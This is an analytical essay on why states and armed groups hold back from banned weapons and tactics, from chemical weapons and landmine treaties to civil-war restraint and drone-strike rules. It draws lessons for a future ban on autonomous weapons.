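The total number of attacks comes from Ukraine's own count. Ukraine (2025) reported 9,905 cases to the OPCW between February 2023 and June 2025, and its latest figure is about 14,000. If the two counts are comparable, the monthly average has fallen from about 340 to about 250. Other governments also accuse Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent that can kill in high doses. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *European spy agencies accuse Russia of widespread chemical weapons usage in Ukraine* (2025) reports that Dutch and German intelligence described the use of both agents as "standard practice". The purpose is to drive soldiers out of their trenches so that ordinary weapons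 can kill them.

Russia has faced light penalties for using chemical weapons in Ukraine, and they add little to the heavy sanctions it was already under because of the invasion. The BBC's *UK sanctions Russian troops over chemical weapons use in Ukraine* reports that Britain has sanctioned Russian troops and two defence ministry centres. On 25 November 2026, 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop and wanted the OPCW to identify the perpetrators, according to Fenbert (2026), in *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents as weapons*. The same week, Russia received 46 votes and failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the OPCW's executive council, according to УНН's *росія вчетверте поспіль не потрапила до Виконавчої ради ОЗХЗ* (2026).

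Ukraine differs from the earlier victims because it could easily make tear gas grenades, but it says its forces do not use them. Replying in kind would do Russia little harm, and Ukraine might lose the support of the governments that signed the November statement. Outside pressure may therefore do more to restrain the side that depends on foreign help than the side that broke the rule first.

### Governments that held back

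Britain and Germany had both joined the protocol and both held large stocks of gas in the Second World War, but neither used gas on the other's troops or cities. Some internal records of their reasoning exist. In July 1944 Churchill asked his military chiefs to study gas attacks on Germany and called it absurd to consider morality on the subject. They advised against the attacks, partly because Germany would retaliate against British cities and partly because gas would slow the Allied advance. Churchill gave way, complaining that he could not prevail against the parsons and the warriors at the same time. *Gas, Norms, and Statistics* (Allison and Herzog, 2019) quotes the German general in charge of chemical troops, who feared "incalculable consequences" for Germany if it had used gas at Normandy.

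The same governments used gas on people who could not retaliate in kind. Italy used it in Ethiopia but not against Britain, and Japan used it in China but generally not against American troops. Germany murdered Jews and others with gas in extermination camps. This was genocide rather than combat, but it shows that disgust at gas was not the reason for Germany's restraint at the front. Iraq used gas on Iranians and Kurds until 1988 but not on the American-led coalition in 1991. In each case the government and its weapons were much the same, but the people it faced differed in their ability to retaliate.

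These comparisons still select governments that used gas at some point. Others had gas and fought weaker enemies without it:

- The Soviet Union had large stocks when it invaded Finland in 1939 and suffered heavy losses, but there is no good evidence that it used gas. Finland could not have responded on any scale. Cold weather offers a practical explanation, since mustard gas freezes well above the temperature of a Finnish winter.
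- Italy did not use gas on Greece in 1940, even when the Greeks were driving its army back. Greece had little or no gas, but its British ally had plenty.
- The United States had not ratified the protocol and had far more gas than Japan, which could not reach American cities. American planners studied gas attacks on Japan in 1945. Roosevelt had promised in 1943 not to use gas first, and the United States kept to that.
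- In Korea, the United States fought North Korean and Chinese armies without using lethal gas. It was still outside the protocol, and its enemies had no known stocks to match its own, though their Soviet ally did.

The Pacific war is the strongest of these examples of restraint without fear of equal retaliation, though Japan could still have gassed American troops on the beaches or resumed large gas attacks in China. The American decision not to use gas did little to protect Japanese civilians, since American bombers burned much of Tokyo and dozens of other cities.

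### Norms, military culture and deterrence

In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), the political scientist Richard Price traces the ban to a taboo. In Horschig and Tezcür's summary, the taboo arose because people believed civilians were especially helpless against gas, not because gas was useless or uniquely horrible. From the beginning, both the inhibition against using gas and the outside response to its use were weaker in zones considered "uncivilized" than in "civilized" ones. Horschig and Tezcür argue that this distinction persists. Western governments quickly expelled dozens of diplomats after Russian agents used a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018. Reports of gas attacks in Darfur in 2016, though less well proven, did not lead to an investigation.

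The analyst Luke O'Brien sees the secrecy and limited scale of many attacks as signs of the taboo's strength. Governments do hide what they expect others to condemn, but as Horschig and Tezcür reply, secrecy cannot explain why outsiders did so little once they knew about the attacks.

Price's explanation is hard to separate from deterrence because the people whom Europeans called uncivilized mostly had no gas. For example, Italy fought Greece, which was European and had a powerful ally, and Ethiopia, which was African and had none. Both explanations predict that Italy would gas only the Ethiopians. Finland fits Price's explanation better because it was European and was not gassed despite having no such ally in the war, but the cold could also explain why gas was not used. American restraint toward Japan fits neither explanation well, because American propaganda often portrayed the Japanese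 as less than human and Japan had limited ability to retaliate.

Jeffrey Legro's *Cooperation under Fire* (1995) offers a third explanation, military culture, meaning the ways of fighting that an armed service considers its own. Legro asked why the powers of the Second World War kept the limits on gas but abandoned those on submarines and on bombing cities, although they feared retaliation in all three cases. British and German officers saw gas as a burden that did not fit how they wanted to fight, whereas the British air force had built itself around bombing. Legro's cases are powers that could retaliate, so they don't show how much culture protects an enemy that can't. If Legro is right, though, the prospects for limiting autonomous weapons are poor, because armies are building their training and plans around drones.

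In a 2019 statistical study, Kovačević, Afrimadona and Claar used Morrow and Jo's data on wars between states to test whether norms or deterrence better explains the non-use of gas. They concluded that norms were the better explanation among states that had chemical weapons. Allison and Herzog replied that the study had misread the data. It described 222 cases of chemical weapons use, but 222 is the number of times Morrow and Jo assessed one side's conduct toward an enemy. Morrow and Jo found no violation in 173 of those assessments.

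Only 29 of the 222 met the study's threshold for use, and six of those concerned germ weapons, banned bullets or an unsupported allegation. That leaves 23 cases from four wars. Eighteen are from the First World War, in which Germany began large-scale gas attacks in 1915 and Britain answered with chlorine several months later. The threat of retaliation did not prevent gas warfare then, although Germany's use was one-sided during those months. The other five cases are from Ethiopia, China and the war between Iraq and Iran.

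Norms may still matter despite the miscount, but five cases in three wars are too few for statistics to distinguish their effect from that of deterrence. The data also omit civil wars, even though most chemical attacks since 1945 have taken place inside states, many of them against civilians.

Allison and Herzog also emphasise military usefulness. Gas is most effective against people who are crowded together, unable to move and unprotected. Modern armies spread out, drive vehicles and carry masks, so they would often gain little by gassing each other even if neither feared retaliation. Villagers and lightly armed rebels have no such protection. The weakness that prevents them from retaliating also makes gas more useful against them, so no comparison of these cases can fully separate the effect of gas being more useful from the effect of the victims being unable to retaliate.

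Deterrence and usefulness together explain most of the record, and they usually favor the same decision. Norms probably matter too, especially in the Pacific and in governments' efforts to hide their attacks. They have been least reliable for people who could not retaliate and so needed them most. Making the ban unconditional did not stop Syria or, on the available evidence, Russia from using chemical weapons, although most other members have complied.

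The ban on gas has advantages that rules on autonomous weapons would lack. Gas carries an old stigma, inspectors monitor compliance with the ban, and gas leaves symptoms and residues that laboratories can identify. Many armies also have little use for gas, while an autonomous drone may be useful against strong and weak enemies alike, and its use is harder to prove. If a state could break the gas ban for years against enemies without gas, a newer ban on autonomous weapons would probably fail more often in similar wars. The first violations may also look minor, as they did with tear gas in Iran and Ukraine. An army might begin by letting its drones choose targets only after losing contact with their operators, and describe this as a technical fallback.

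## Landmine and cluster bomb bans when the enemy is not bound

Nearly every state has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, so a member at war with another state will usually face another member. But several major military powers have joined neither the ban on antipersonnel mines nor the ban on cluster munitions, so a member of those bans may have to fight an enemy that has the weapon and never promised not to use it. For about twenty years, members rarely broke the bans. Then, in 2025 and early 2026, Lithuania left both, and Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland left the mine ban.

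### How the two bans work

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, or Ottawa Convention, covers mines that explode when a person steps on, touches or comes near them. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), members undertake "never under any circumstances" to use, produce, stockpile or transfer such mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their minefields, and they cannot attach reservations. A mine that a soldier sets off by pressing a button remains legal because a person decides to fire it, and many governments want to make a similar distinction for autonomous weapons.

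The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions uses the same "never under any circumstances" wording for bombs, shells and rockets that scatter smaller explosives over a wide area. Many of these smaller explosives fail to go off and, like mines, continue to kill people for years.

An enemy's use of the weapon does not release a member from the mine ban or the cluster munitions ban. A member may leave either treaty if it gives six months' notice and explains why, but if it is at war when the six months run out, the treaty binds it until the war ends. ASIL (2025) notes that the United States, China, India and Israel are outside the mine ban. Russia is too, and none of the five has joined the cluster munitions ban.

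### The record before 2022

The mine ban changed what armies owned. According to Landmine Monitor (2025), the yearly report of the campaign behind the treaty, 94 members have destroyed more than 55 million mines. Greece and Ukraine missed their destruction deadlines, in 2008 and 2010 respectively, and still hold stocks. *Leaving the Landmine Ban Treaty Puts Civilians at Risk* (Wareham and Lodenius, 2025) reports that the number of countries producing mines fell from dozens to about a dozen, and Human Rights Watch (2024) reports a "virtual end" to transfers. Members' forces rarely laid mines. The clearest exception was Yemen, whose Republican Guard mined an area near the capital during the 2011 uprising. Members of the cluster munitions ban finished destroying their declared stocks in 2023, and no member is confirmed to have used the weapon after joining.

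Some non-members also limited their use of mines. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the United States used antipersonnel mines only once after the treaty came into force, in Afghanistan in 2002. US forces spent most of the next two decades fighting insurgents, and mines are of little use to an army that has to patrol the same roads its enemy uses. Myanmar's army, by contrast, has laid mines every year since the Landmine Monitor began in 1999.

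Cluster munitions are more useful to an attacker with aircraft and artillery, and strong states not bound by a ban have used them on weaker enemies. American and British forces fired nearly 13,000 in Iraq in 2003, before the convention existed. A Saudi-led coalition dropped them on Yemen from 2015. The Houthi forces there could not respond in kind, but the coalition's suppliers had influence. In 2016 the United States suspended deliveries of cluster bombs, and in December of that year Saudi Arabia said it would stop using its British-made ones. Reports of new cluster munition attacks in Yemen then largely stopped. This fits Appel and Prorok's finding that a state's partners can restrain it even when its victims cannot.

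Britain joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions in 2010 and has since bombed Libya, Iraq and Syria without using cluster munitions. But the United States, which has not joined, flew in the same campaigns and does not seem to have used them either, so the treaty may not explain Britain's restraint.

Much of the good compliance record probably came from states that gave up little. Finland and Poland joined the mine ban only in 2012, when they were confident their armies had alternatives. Finland, Poland, Estonia and Latvia never joined the ban on cluster munitions, and India, Pakistan and South Korea, which all have heavily armed borders, joined neither ban. Nobody has counted how many members expected a war in which mines would matter, so the share of compliance that required no military sacrifice is unknown. Some compliance did require sacrifice, since Finland has a long border with Russia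 and destroyed a million mines, though its armed forces said in 2022 that they did not see mines as "a critical and necessary capability".

Treaty members that are fighting armed groups provide a better test. Landmine Monitor found that such groups had recently laid mines in ten member states, including Colombia, Mali and Nigeria, but identified no new use by those governments. The governments appear to have kept the ban against enemies that could not join the treaty and were using mines themselves. This is some of the best evidence that a stronger side can keep a weapons ban without reciprocity. However, reporting from the Sahel is poor, so some government use may have been missed. Mines also mainly suit fighters who hide and wait for the enemy, so these governments may have given up less than they would under a ban on autonomous drones, which would suit an army searching for those fighters.

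### The exits of 2025 and 2026

| State | Ban | Gave notice | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | September 2024 | March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Mines | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Mines | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Mines | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Lithuania had never owned cluster munitions, but it argued that it should not deny itself an effective weapon against a large invasion while Russia was using that weapon in Ukraine. The defence ministers of the Baltic states and Poland gave a similar reason for leaving the mine ban. In a joint statement in March 2025, they said threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had "significantly increased" and their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" (quoted in Liang, 2025, *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*). Finland's prime minister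 said the country faced no immediate military threat but wanted to prepare for changes in its security.

Some of their own generals had disagreed. In January 2024, Latvia's armed forces advised against leaving, and their commander said there were "far more efficient and modern weapon systems than landmines". Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024, three months before the joint statement, that there was no current need to leave. In Finland, the company Insta had developed a munition, legal under the treaty, that a drone can drop and an operator sets off. Wareham and Lodenius, who campaign against mines, conclude that the governments mostly wanted to show they would do anything to defend themselves.

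*Från umbärlig till nödvändig?*, a report by the Swedish defence research agency (FOI), gives more weight to military reasons. It finds that political shifts in Finland and the United States contributed to Finland's decision, as did Finland's population and economy, but that the most important factor was a new assessment of Russian strategy and tactics based on the war in Ukraine. Russia's minefields had helped stop the Ukrainian offensive of 2023.

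The treaty does not let members leave during a war, which may also have pushed states that feared a war to leave before one began. The Estonian think tank ICDS explains that the five states left while they still could, after seeing that Ukraine was unable to leave because it was at war.

### Ukraine's attempt to suspend the mine ban

Ukraine joined the Mine Ban Treaty in 2005, and in late 2024 it still had about 4.3 million Soviet-era mines to destroy. It has used antipersonnel mines since 2022 and received more from the United States in 2024, both in violation of the treaty, according to Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025). President Zelensky signed a decree on 29 June 2025 proposing that Ukraine withdraw. On 18 July Ukraine instead notified the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty until the war ends.

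The treaty has no provision for suspension. Ukraine relies on a general rule in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties that sometimes lets a state suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. Ukraine says it could not have foreseen Russia's invasion when it joined. ICDS finds this argument hard to defend, because the whole purpose of the ban is to restrain armies in wartime. In December 2025, at a meeting Ukraine did not attend, the other members declared that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation".

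Ukraine faced few consequences for the violation. The United States, its most powerful supporter, had supplied some of the mines, so using them put no American help at risk. Donors gave Ukraine $252 million for mine clearance and related work in 2024, more than any other country received. Ukraine says it does not use tear gas, even though Russia does. It may treat mines differently partly because no ally has offered it tear gas and because mines do more to stop an advance. ICDS reports that Ukraine lays fewer mines than Russia and places them more selectively, which suggests it still sees reasons for restraint.

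### Developments up to December 2026

No other country has left the mine ban. It had 166 members in late 2025. Since then five have left and Lebanon has joined, and MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) puts membership at 162. Ukraine is still a member. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that the 2026 Monitor again found Ukraine using mines, and also found new use by Russia, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran. The United States loosened its own policy in December 2025, when its defence secretary lifted the geographic limits on American forces' use of mines.

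Finland, Lithuania and Poland said they would produce mines after leaving the treaty. Finland's plans are the most detailed. Its armed forces want a million mines from domestic factories for about 100 million euros, with production starting in 2028, according to Demokraatti's *Puolustusvoimat* (2026). Finland has to buy at home partly because most of its partners are still in the treaty and cannot sell it mines. A Finnish colonel said the army would lay no live mines in peacetime. The Baltic states also plan to lay theirs only if fighting breaks out.

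### What the exits say about ratification

All five states that left are democracies that had ratified the treaty. Morrow's evidence that ratification restrains democracies even against an enemy outside the treaty was already thin, and these exits weaken it further, at least for cases where the enemy is stronger and the weapon is useful. They also fit von Stein's doubts that commitments last once the reasons for joining are gone. But the five exits count for less than five independent cases would, because the governments feared the same enemy and four of them announced their plans together.

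Six NATO members in the treaty had a land border with Russia, and all except Norway left. Norway shows that a state in this position can choose to stay, but one out of six is a poor result for a rule that is supposed to hold whatever the enemy does. Defenders of the treaty can reply that 97 percent of its members stayed, though most of those have no reason to expect a Russian invasion.

The argument that leaving openly is different from cheating is stronger. The five governments went through their parliaments, gave their reasons and had to obey the ban until their notice ran out, which gave their neighbours months of warning. If they had thought the treaty meaningless, they could have stayed in and bought mines secretly. Leaving also creates difficulties. Finland has had trouble finding a supplier, and it is hard to plan a joint defence with Sweden, which interprets the ban strictly.

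Legal withdrawal, however, protects people in the weapon's path for only a few months longer than a violation would. An AI weapons treaty with a similar withdrawal clause would probably lose its most exposed members before a war rather than during one. They could also return to the weapon faster than states leaving the mine ban. Finland needs until 2028 to start making mines, while an army might make its drones autonomous with a software update.

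### Armed groups that promised not to use mines

Armed groups cannot join either treaty. Since 2000 the Swiss organisation Geneva Call has offered them a substitute, the Deed of Commitment. A group's leaders promise never to use antipersonnel mines, including home-made ones that the victim sets off, and agree to let Geneva Call check that they comply. The promise does not depend on what the government they are fighting does. About fifty groups have signed.

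Geneva Call says that most of the armed groups that signed its pledge against landmines have kept it. For example, the Polisario Front, which wants independence for Western Sahara, signed in 2005 and later destroyed about 20,000 stockpiled mines, even though its opponent, Morocco, has not joined the mine ban treaty. A ceasefire was in force at the time, so the mines were less useful to the group than they would have been in a war.

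Much of the other evidence comes from the groups' own reports and from visits they agree to. Accusations from their enemies are no more reliable. The Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) signed in 2006, and the Turkish army blamed it for a mine that killed several soldiers in 2009. Turkish prosecutors later accused one of the army's own generals of ordering the mine to be laid.

Groups that want foreign governments to recognise them have the most to gain from signing. The jihadist groups that lay mines in the Sahel have little use for such recognition. As with states, the groups that sign may therefore be those already inclined to stop using mines. A similar pledge on autonomous drones might attract some of the same signatories, but it would be harder to check. Inspectors can count mines and watch a group blow them up, whereas a group can delete targeting software in front of witnesses and keep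 a copy.

### Why the weaker side may want AI weapons most

A ban can fail because a strong state has nothing to fear from breaking it, but the mine ban lost members because weaker states thought it would handicap them. Ukraine's foreign ministry complained that Russia's mines had created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". Mines let a small army hold a long front. Autonomous drones could do the same, and they can keep attacking when the enemy jams the radio link to their operators. A small democracy next to a large hostile neighbour might be among the first to leave an AI weapons treaty, or might never join.

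Armed groups could have the same motive. If they learn to build autonomous drones, they will have a stronger reason to use them than the state they are fighting, since they have few other ways to reach its forces. The state could then cite their drones as grounds for using its own.

Treaty drafters could try to keep threatened states in the treaty by letting members use the weapon against any enemy that used it first, as many reservations to the 1925 gas protocol did. Finland might have found a mine ban with such a clause easier to accept. But the clause would also let a government ignore the rule when fighting an armed group by claiming that the group had used an autonomous drone first, and the group would find it hard to prove otherwise.

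## Restraint in wars between states and armed groups

A government fighting rebels can often break a rule without fearing the same in return, and such wars now far outnumber wars between states. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) recorded 65 conflicts in 2025 that involved at least one state, the most in its data, which begin in 1946. Eight were between states, and the other 57 were between a state and an armed group. Those 57 accounted for a smaller share of the violence than of the conflicts, since the war between Russia and Ukraine alone caused about 62 percent of the year's battle deaths. The statistics of Morrow, Wallace, and Valentino and colleagues leave out wars between states and armed groups.

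Research on civil wars mostly measures violence against civilians, so it is an imperfect guide to rules on autonomous weapons, which would also protect enemy fighters. A government may spare civilians because it wants their support, but it does not have that reason to spare enemy fighters.

The usual death counts also understate the harm governments do to civilians. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict Trends*, attributes almost 5,900 of about 76,500 deaths from one-sided violence in 2025 to governments. One-sided violence means the deliberate killing of civilians, so the figure omits civilians killed when a government bombs a nearby military target.

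### How often governments and rebels held back

Stanton's *Violence and Restraint in Civil War* records whether each side in every civil war from 1989 to 2010 used four severe forms of violence against civilians.

| Form of violence | Governments | Rebel groups |
|---|---|---|
| Massacres | 24.5% | 30.1% |
| Burning homes or crops | 47.1% | 27.2% |
| Bombing or shelling civilian targets (for rebels, bombs in public places) | 21.6% | 29.1% |
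| Permanent expulsion | 13.7% | 10.8% |
| None of the four | 49.0% | 41.8% |

About half the governments used none of the four, although few of their opponents could have shelled a city in return. But a government can avoid all four and still torture prisoners or make people disappear. Governments also burned homes about twice as often as they massacred or bombed civilians. In Turkey in the 1990s, security forces emptied Kurdish villages before destroying them, often mistreating the villagers but killing relatively few. Some governments may choose methods that draw less condemnation, as Assad did when he used chlorine instead of sarin.

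Stanton explains a government's restraint by its need for support at home and abroad. Leaders have more to lose from violence if they answer to voters, draw support from many ethnic or religious groups, or have a new and shaky hold on power. Under the dictator Suharto, Indonesian soldiers killed civilians in the rebellious province of Aceh and left the bodies in public as a warning. After Suharto fell in 1998, the new civilian leaders tried to rein in the army and negotiate. The improvement was uneven, since the government declared martial law in Aceh in 2003 and launched a large offensive before the two sides made peace in 2005.

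Stanton's theory also explains why so many governments use indiscriminate force. A government that relies on one ethnic group or region loses little support by attacking another, and it may gain if those people are feeding and hiding the rebels. Sudan's government did this in Darfur.

### Rebels who want recognition

Rebels are usually the weaker side, so they might show restraint only because they fear what the army would do to them. Better evidence of other motives comes from groups that showed restraint even though the government was already abusing people on their side.

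In *Compliant Rebels*, a study of rebel groups active between 1989 and 2009, Jo argues that groups seeking legitimacy are more likely to follow international law. Such groups have a political programme, close ties to the population or foreign sponsors who care about human rights. In El Salvador, the left-wing FMLN generally treated civilians and captured soldiers well. It kidnapped and killed some government sympathisers, but a UN commission found that the Salvadoran military committed the vast majority of the war's abuses. The FMLN later became a political party. In Sierra Leone, the Revolutionary United Front massacred and maimed civilians, and won 2 percent of the vote after the war.

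Few armed groups accept outside scrutiny. Jo reports that 30 percent let the Red Cross visit their detainees, but the supporting count, 47 of 251 groups, comes to 19 percent.

Secessionist rebels need other states to recognise their new country. Tanisha Fazal (2017) reports in *Rebellion, War Aims & the Laws of War* that they are 30 percent less likely than other rebels to target civilians and about half as likely to use child soldiers. During Eritrea's war of independence, the main rebel movement gave surrendering Ethiopian troops fairly decent conditions, while Ethiopia mistreated the rebels it captured.

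Armed groups sometimes spare civilians for reasons unrelated to the law. Secessionists mostly operate among the people they hope to govern, so attacking those people would be self-defeating. Reciprocity still matters in civil wars, where rebels were three times more likely to target civilians once the government had done so.

Fazal also finds that other states have seldom rewarded secessionists for good behaviour and have often let violators go unpunished. According to the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), Fazal warns in a later book, *Wars of Law*, that this lack of reward could make secessionists less likely to comply. A secessionist group that kept its drones under human control in the hope of recognition would face the same problem.

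### Fear of the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) can try individuals from either side for war crimes and crimes against humanity, so in principle it could deter a government whose victims cannot retaliate. Jo and Simmons tested this in *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?* (2016) by comparing how many civilians were intentionally killed between 1989 and 2011 by 264 rebel groups and by the governments of 101 states that had experienced a civil war since 1945. The table shows their estimates for a side that would otherwise have killed 100 civilians.

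| Change | Killed by the government | Killed by a rebel group |
|---|---|---|
| The state ratifies the court's statute | 53 | No clear change |
| The court takes one more action a year for three years | 57 | 83 |
| The state strengthens its own laws on such crimes by one step | 61 | No clear change |

Rebels appear to have responded to the court's actions (preliminary examinations, investigations and arrest warrants), but not to changes in the law. Well-disciplined secessionists may have been easier to deter than other rebels, though the evidence is only weakly significant.

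Among governments, members of the court killed fewer civilians the more foreign aid they received. Aid had little effect on non-members, and membership had much less effect on states that received no aid. Jo and Simmons conclude that the risk of trial works together with the risk of losing outside support. Appel and Prorok's findings on allies and trading partners are consistent with this.

Selection probably makes the estimates too favourable to the court, and Jo and Simmons acknowledge that they could not fully solve this problem. They also measure the court's activity with a single worldwide figure for each year, so other changes over the same years could have produced part of the effect.

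Darfur shows how little the court can do against determined killers. In 2005 the UN Security Council referred the conflict to the court, which issued warrants for Sudan's president in 2009 and 2010. Jo and Simmons themselves list Sudan among the places where the court had little effect. In 2025 a paramilitary force massacred civilians in El Fasher, a city in Darfur.

The United States, Russia, China and India have not joined the International Criminal Court. Breaking an AI weapons treaty would not automatically be a crime the court could try. The court's members would have to add the offence to its statute, as they did for blinding lasers in 2017.

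### Limits on air strikes in Afghanistan

In Afghanistan, the NATO-led force restricted its own firepower even though its enemy was much weaker and had no aircraft. By 2007, American leaders had begun to see that civilian deaths were undermining the mission, and the force's commanders were issuing directives to reduce them. International forces still caused 828 civilian deaths in 2008, according to War on the Rocks' *Civilian Lives and the Fate of Campaigns*.

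In May 2009, American air strikes on the village of Garani killed at least 26 civilians. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Directive on Air Strikes* (2009) reports that the military's investigators found the strikes lawful but recommended tactics that gave priority to avoiding civilian casualties unless there was a direct or imminent threat. The rules that followed therefore went beyond what the United States thought the law required.

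General Stanley McChrystal, who took command that June, issued a directive in July telling leaders to limit air strikes on homes and other places where civilians were likely to be hit. The goal was to reserve close air support for troops in imminent danger of being overrun, according to the Los Angeles Times (2009). McChrystal accepted that this put troops at risk but thought alienating the population was more dangerous. "The Taliban cannot militarily defeat us - but we can defeat ourselves," he wrote in the directive, which the ICRC reproduces in *Tactical Directive on the Employment of Force*.

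The Taliban did not reciprocate. A UN report attributed 1,160 civilian deaths to them and other insurgents, and an American spokesman said they fired from villagers' houses to provoke air strikes.

The directive required less change from British pilots. Senior Royal Air Force officers said it brought the whole force into line with procedures the British had long followed, under which a pilot in any doubt did not release the weapon (AIN, 2009). Military culture may therefore explain British restraint better than the campaign's strategy does.

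The limits angered some American soldiers, who said the rules put them in greater danger. The Spokesman-Review's *Petraeus affirms restrictions* reports that General David Petraeus, McChrystal's successor, kept the limits in August 2010. But he barred subordinate commanders from tightening them without approval, a change that DVIDS's *ISAF Commander Issues Updated Tactical Directive* (2010) describes as one of the main refinements. Officers had apparently been adding their own restrictions. General John Allen issued another version in November 2011, so the policy outlasted two changes of command.

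The restraint in Afghanistan did not outlast the strategy behind it. By 2017 most foreign troops had left and the Afghan army was doing most of the fighting on the ground. That October the defence secretary, James Mattis, told Congress that American forces no longer had to be in contact with the Taliban to call in air strikes. The UN mission in Afghanistan attributed 359 civilian deaths to air strikes in 2009, 171 in 2010 and about 700 in 2019. The rules account for only part of these changes, because the number of strikes also changed and the Afghan air force caused some of the deaths in 2019.

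### Evidence that harming civilians backfires

McChrystal's argument has some statistical support. Luke Condra, Joseph Felter, Radha Iyengar and Jacob Shapiro analysed 4,000 civilian casualties and 25,000 clashes in Afghanistan. PRI (2013) reports that each incident in which civilians were harmed led to about six more clashes with insurgents. In a 2010 talk covered by RFE/RL, Shapiro said that avoiding two such incidents would mean one fewer attack in an average district over the next six weeks. The two figures differ by a factor of about twelve, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

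The reaction in Afghanistan was also local. Condra and colleagues found no increase in attacks after civilians died in neighbouring areas. An army that kills civilians in an area it patrols therefore exposes its own troops to revenge attacks there. A state that only sends drones avoids this risk because it has no patrols in the area.

In *Who Takes the Blame?* (2012), Condra and Shapiro studied Iraq, where attacks on coalition forces rose after the coalition killed civilians and fell after insurgents did. They think civilians punished whichever side had done the killing by giving or withholding information. But the response depended on local politics. In Sunni areas, where insurgents were most popular, attacks did not fall after insurgents killed civilians, and in mixed areas attacks did not rise after the coalition did. Shapiro and Andrew Shaver later found more direct evidence for this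 explanation in declassified records, which show that civilians gave coalition forces fewer tips after the coalition killed civilians and more after insurgents did.

*Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy* (Felter and Shapiro, 2017) uses these results to defend what NATO called "courageous restraint". The law requires commanders to weigh harm to civilians against the military value of a strike. If that harm also deprives the army of information and creates new enemies, the strike has less military value than it seems to.

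Indiscriminate force does not always backfire, however. Because Russian gunners in Chechnya often shelled villages more or less at random, the political scientist Jason Lyall was able to compare shelled villages with similar ones that had been spared. His 2009 study found that insurgent attacks from the shelled villages fell by 24 percent relative to the others. The shelling may have frightened villagers or turned them against the rebels. Another possible reason is that the Russian army relied less on tips from friendly civilians than the coalition in Iraq did.

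On this evidence, a government that needs tips from the population and has soldiers living among it has good reason to avoid killing civilians, but one that is willing to terrorise a region may conclude that terror works. Neither conclusion is a reason for a rule against autonomous weapons in particular. If autonomous drones killed fewer bystanders than artillery, a commander who took McChrystal's argument seriously might want to use more of them.

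### The American standard for drone strikes outside war zones

In May 2013 President Obama approved a policy for strikes outside "areas of active hostilities", such as those on suspected terrorists in Yemen and Somalia. The target had to pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans, and capture had to be infeasible. Officials also needed "near certainty" that the target was present and that no civilians would be hurt. This again went beyond what the government thought the law required. The people at risk from the strikes had no drones to strike back with, and many lived under governments that had consented to the strikes.

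The government used its own intelligence to judge whether a strike met the standard. In January 2015 a strike near the Afghan-Pakistani border killed two hostages held by al-Qaeda, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto. The government said it had not known they were there. The government could also exempt a place from the policy by declaring it an area of active hostilities, as the Trump administration did with parts of Yemen and Somalia in early 2017.

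Later that year President Trump replaced the policy with rules that no longer required an imminent threat and let commanders in the field approve more strikes. The new rules still generally required "near certainty" that civilians would not be harmed, but the New York Times reported in 2021 that the plans for some countries required only "reasonable certainty" for adult civilian men. When President Biden took office in 2021, he brought back White House approval for most strikes, and in 2022 he restored much of the 2013 standard. In early 2025 the second Trump administration loosened the rules again.

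The policy changed direction three times in twelve years. None of the changes needed a vote in Congress or notice to another state, and some became public only years later. The states that left the mine ban, by contrast, had to give reasons and wait six months. A government could drop a national policy on autonomous weapons as quickly as this one changed, and an enemy or an ally might not find out until after the first strikes.

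The 2013 standard still shows that a government can accept limits when its victims cannot retaliate. Critics at home, foreign governments whose cooperation the United States needed, and Obama's own views probably all contributed to its adoption. The history of the policy does not show how much each mattered.

### Training, command and soldiers' values

Directives and policies work only if the people with the weapons follow them. The ICRC's *The Roots of Restraint in War* (2018) brought together research on the armies of Australia and the Philippines and on armed groups in Colombia, Mali and South Sudan, and sorted these forces by how tightly leaders controlled their fighters.

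In armies and centralised groups, leaders can shape behaviour through orders, punishment and training. Training was more effective when it was intensive, came from people the soldiers respected and tested them under stress. Peers can undermine what instructors teach through a unit's jokes, songs and initiation rituals. In loosely organised groups, commanders had less control, and elders, religious leaders or local businesspeople sometimes had more influence.

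An ICRC study from 2004 recommended teaching soldiers the law and paying less attention to their values, on the grounds that combat would erode those values. The 2018 study concluded that legal rules have more effect when soldiers connect them to values they already hold, such as professional honour or religious duty. Soldiers who think that killing a prisoner would disgrace them have a reason to refuse even if nobody is watching and the enemy kills the prisoners it takes. Constructivists expect this kind of restraint.

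The research relied heavily on interviews and surveys, which measure what soldiers think more reliably than what they do in battle. The ICRC also trains armies, so it has an interest in finding that training works. Soldiers' values restrain autonomous weapons only through the people who build, program and launch them. When AI just recommends targets, an officer who has absorbed the rules might still reject a name on the list, given enough time and information to doubt it.

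### When restraint lasted

Dependence on outside support is the source of restraint with the broadest evidence. It appears in Stanton's theory, in Jo's and Fazal's work on rebels, and in Jo and Simmons's results on aid. But it restrains a government only if the supporter makes its help conditional. The Salvadoran army, for example, depended on American money and weapons for most of the war but still committed massacres.

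The clearest restraint by a strong side was in Afghanistan, where foreign forces held back because they needed local cooperation. That restraint lasted while large numbers of foreign troops had to live and patrol among Afghans, and it weakened after most of them left. Autonomous drones could further reduce the need for cooperation by letting a state fight where it has no soldiers and wants nothing from the inhabitants except that they stop fighting.

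Tight command, by contrast, does not give a government a reason to hold back. It helps leaders who want restraint, whether Eritrean rebels or American generals, get it from their troops, but it works equally well for leaders who want massacres. Autonomous weapons would tighten command in this sense because a limit written into their software would apply to every drone at once, but the limit would be just as easy to remove.

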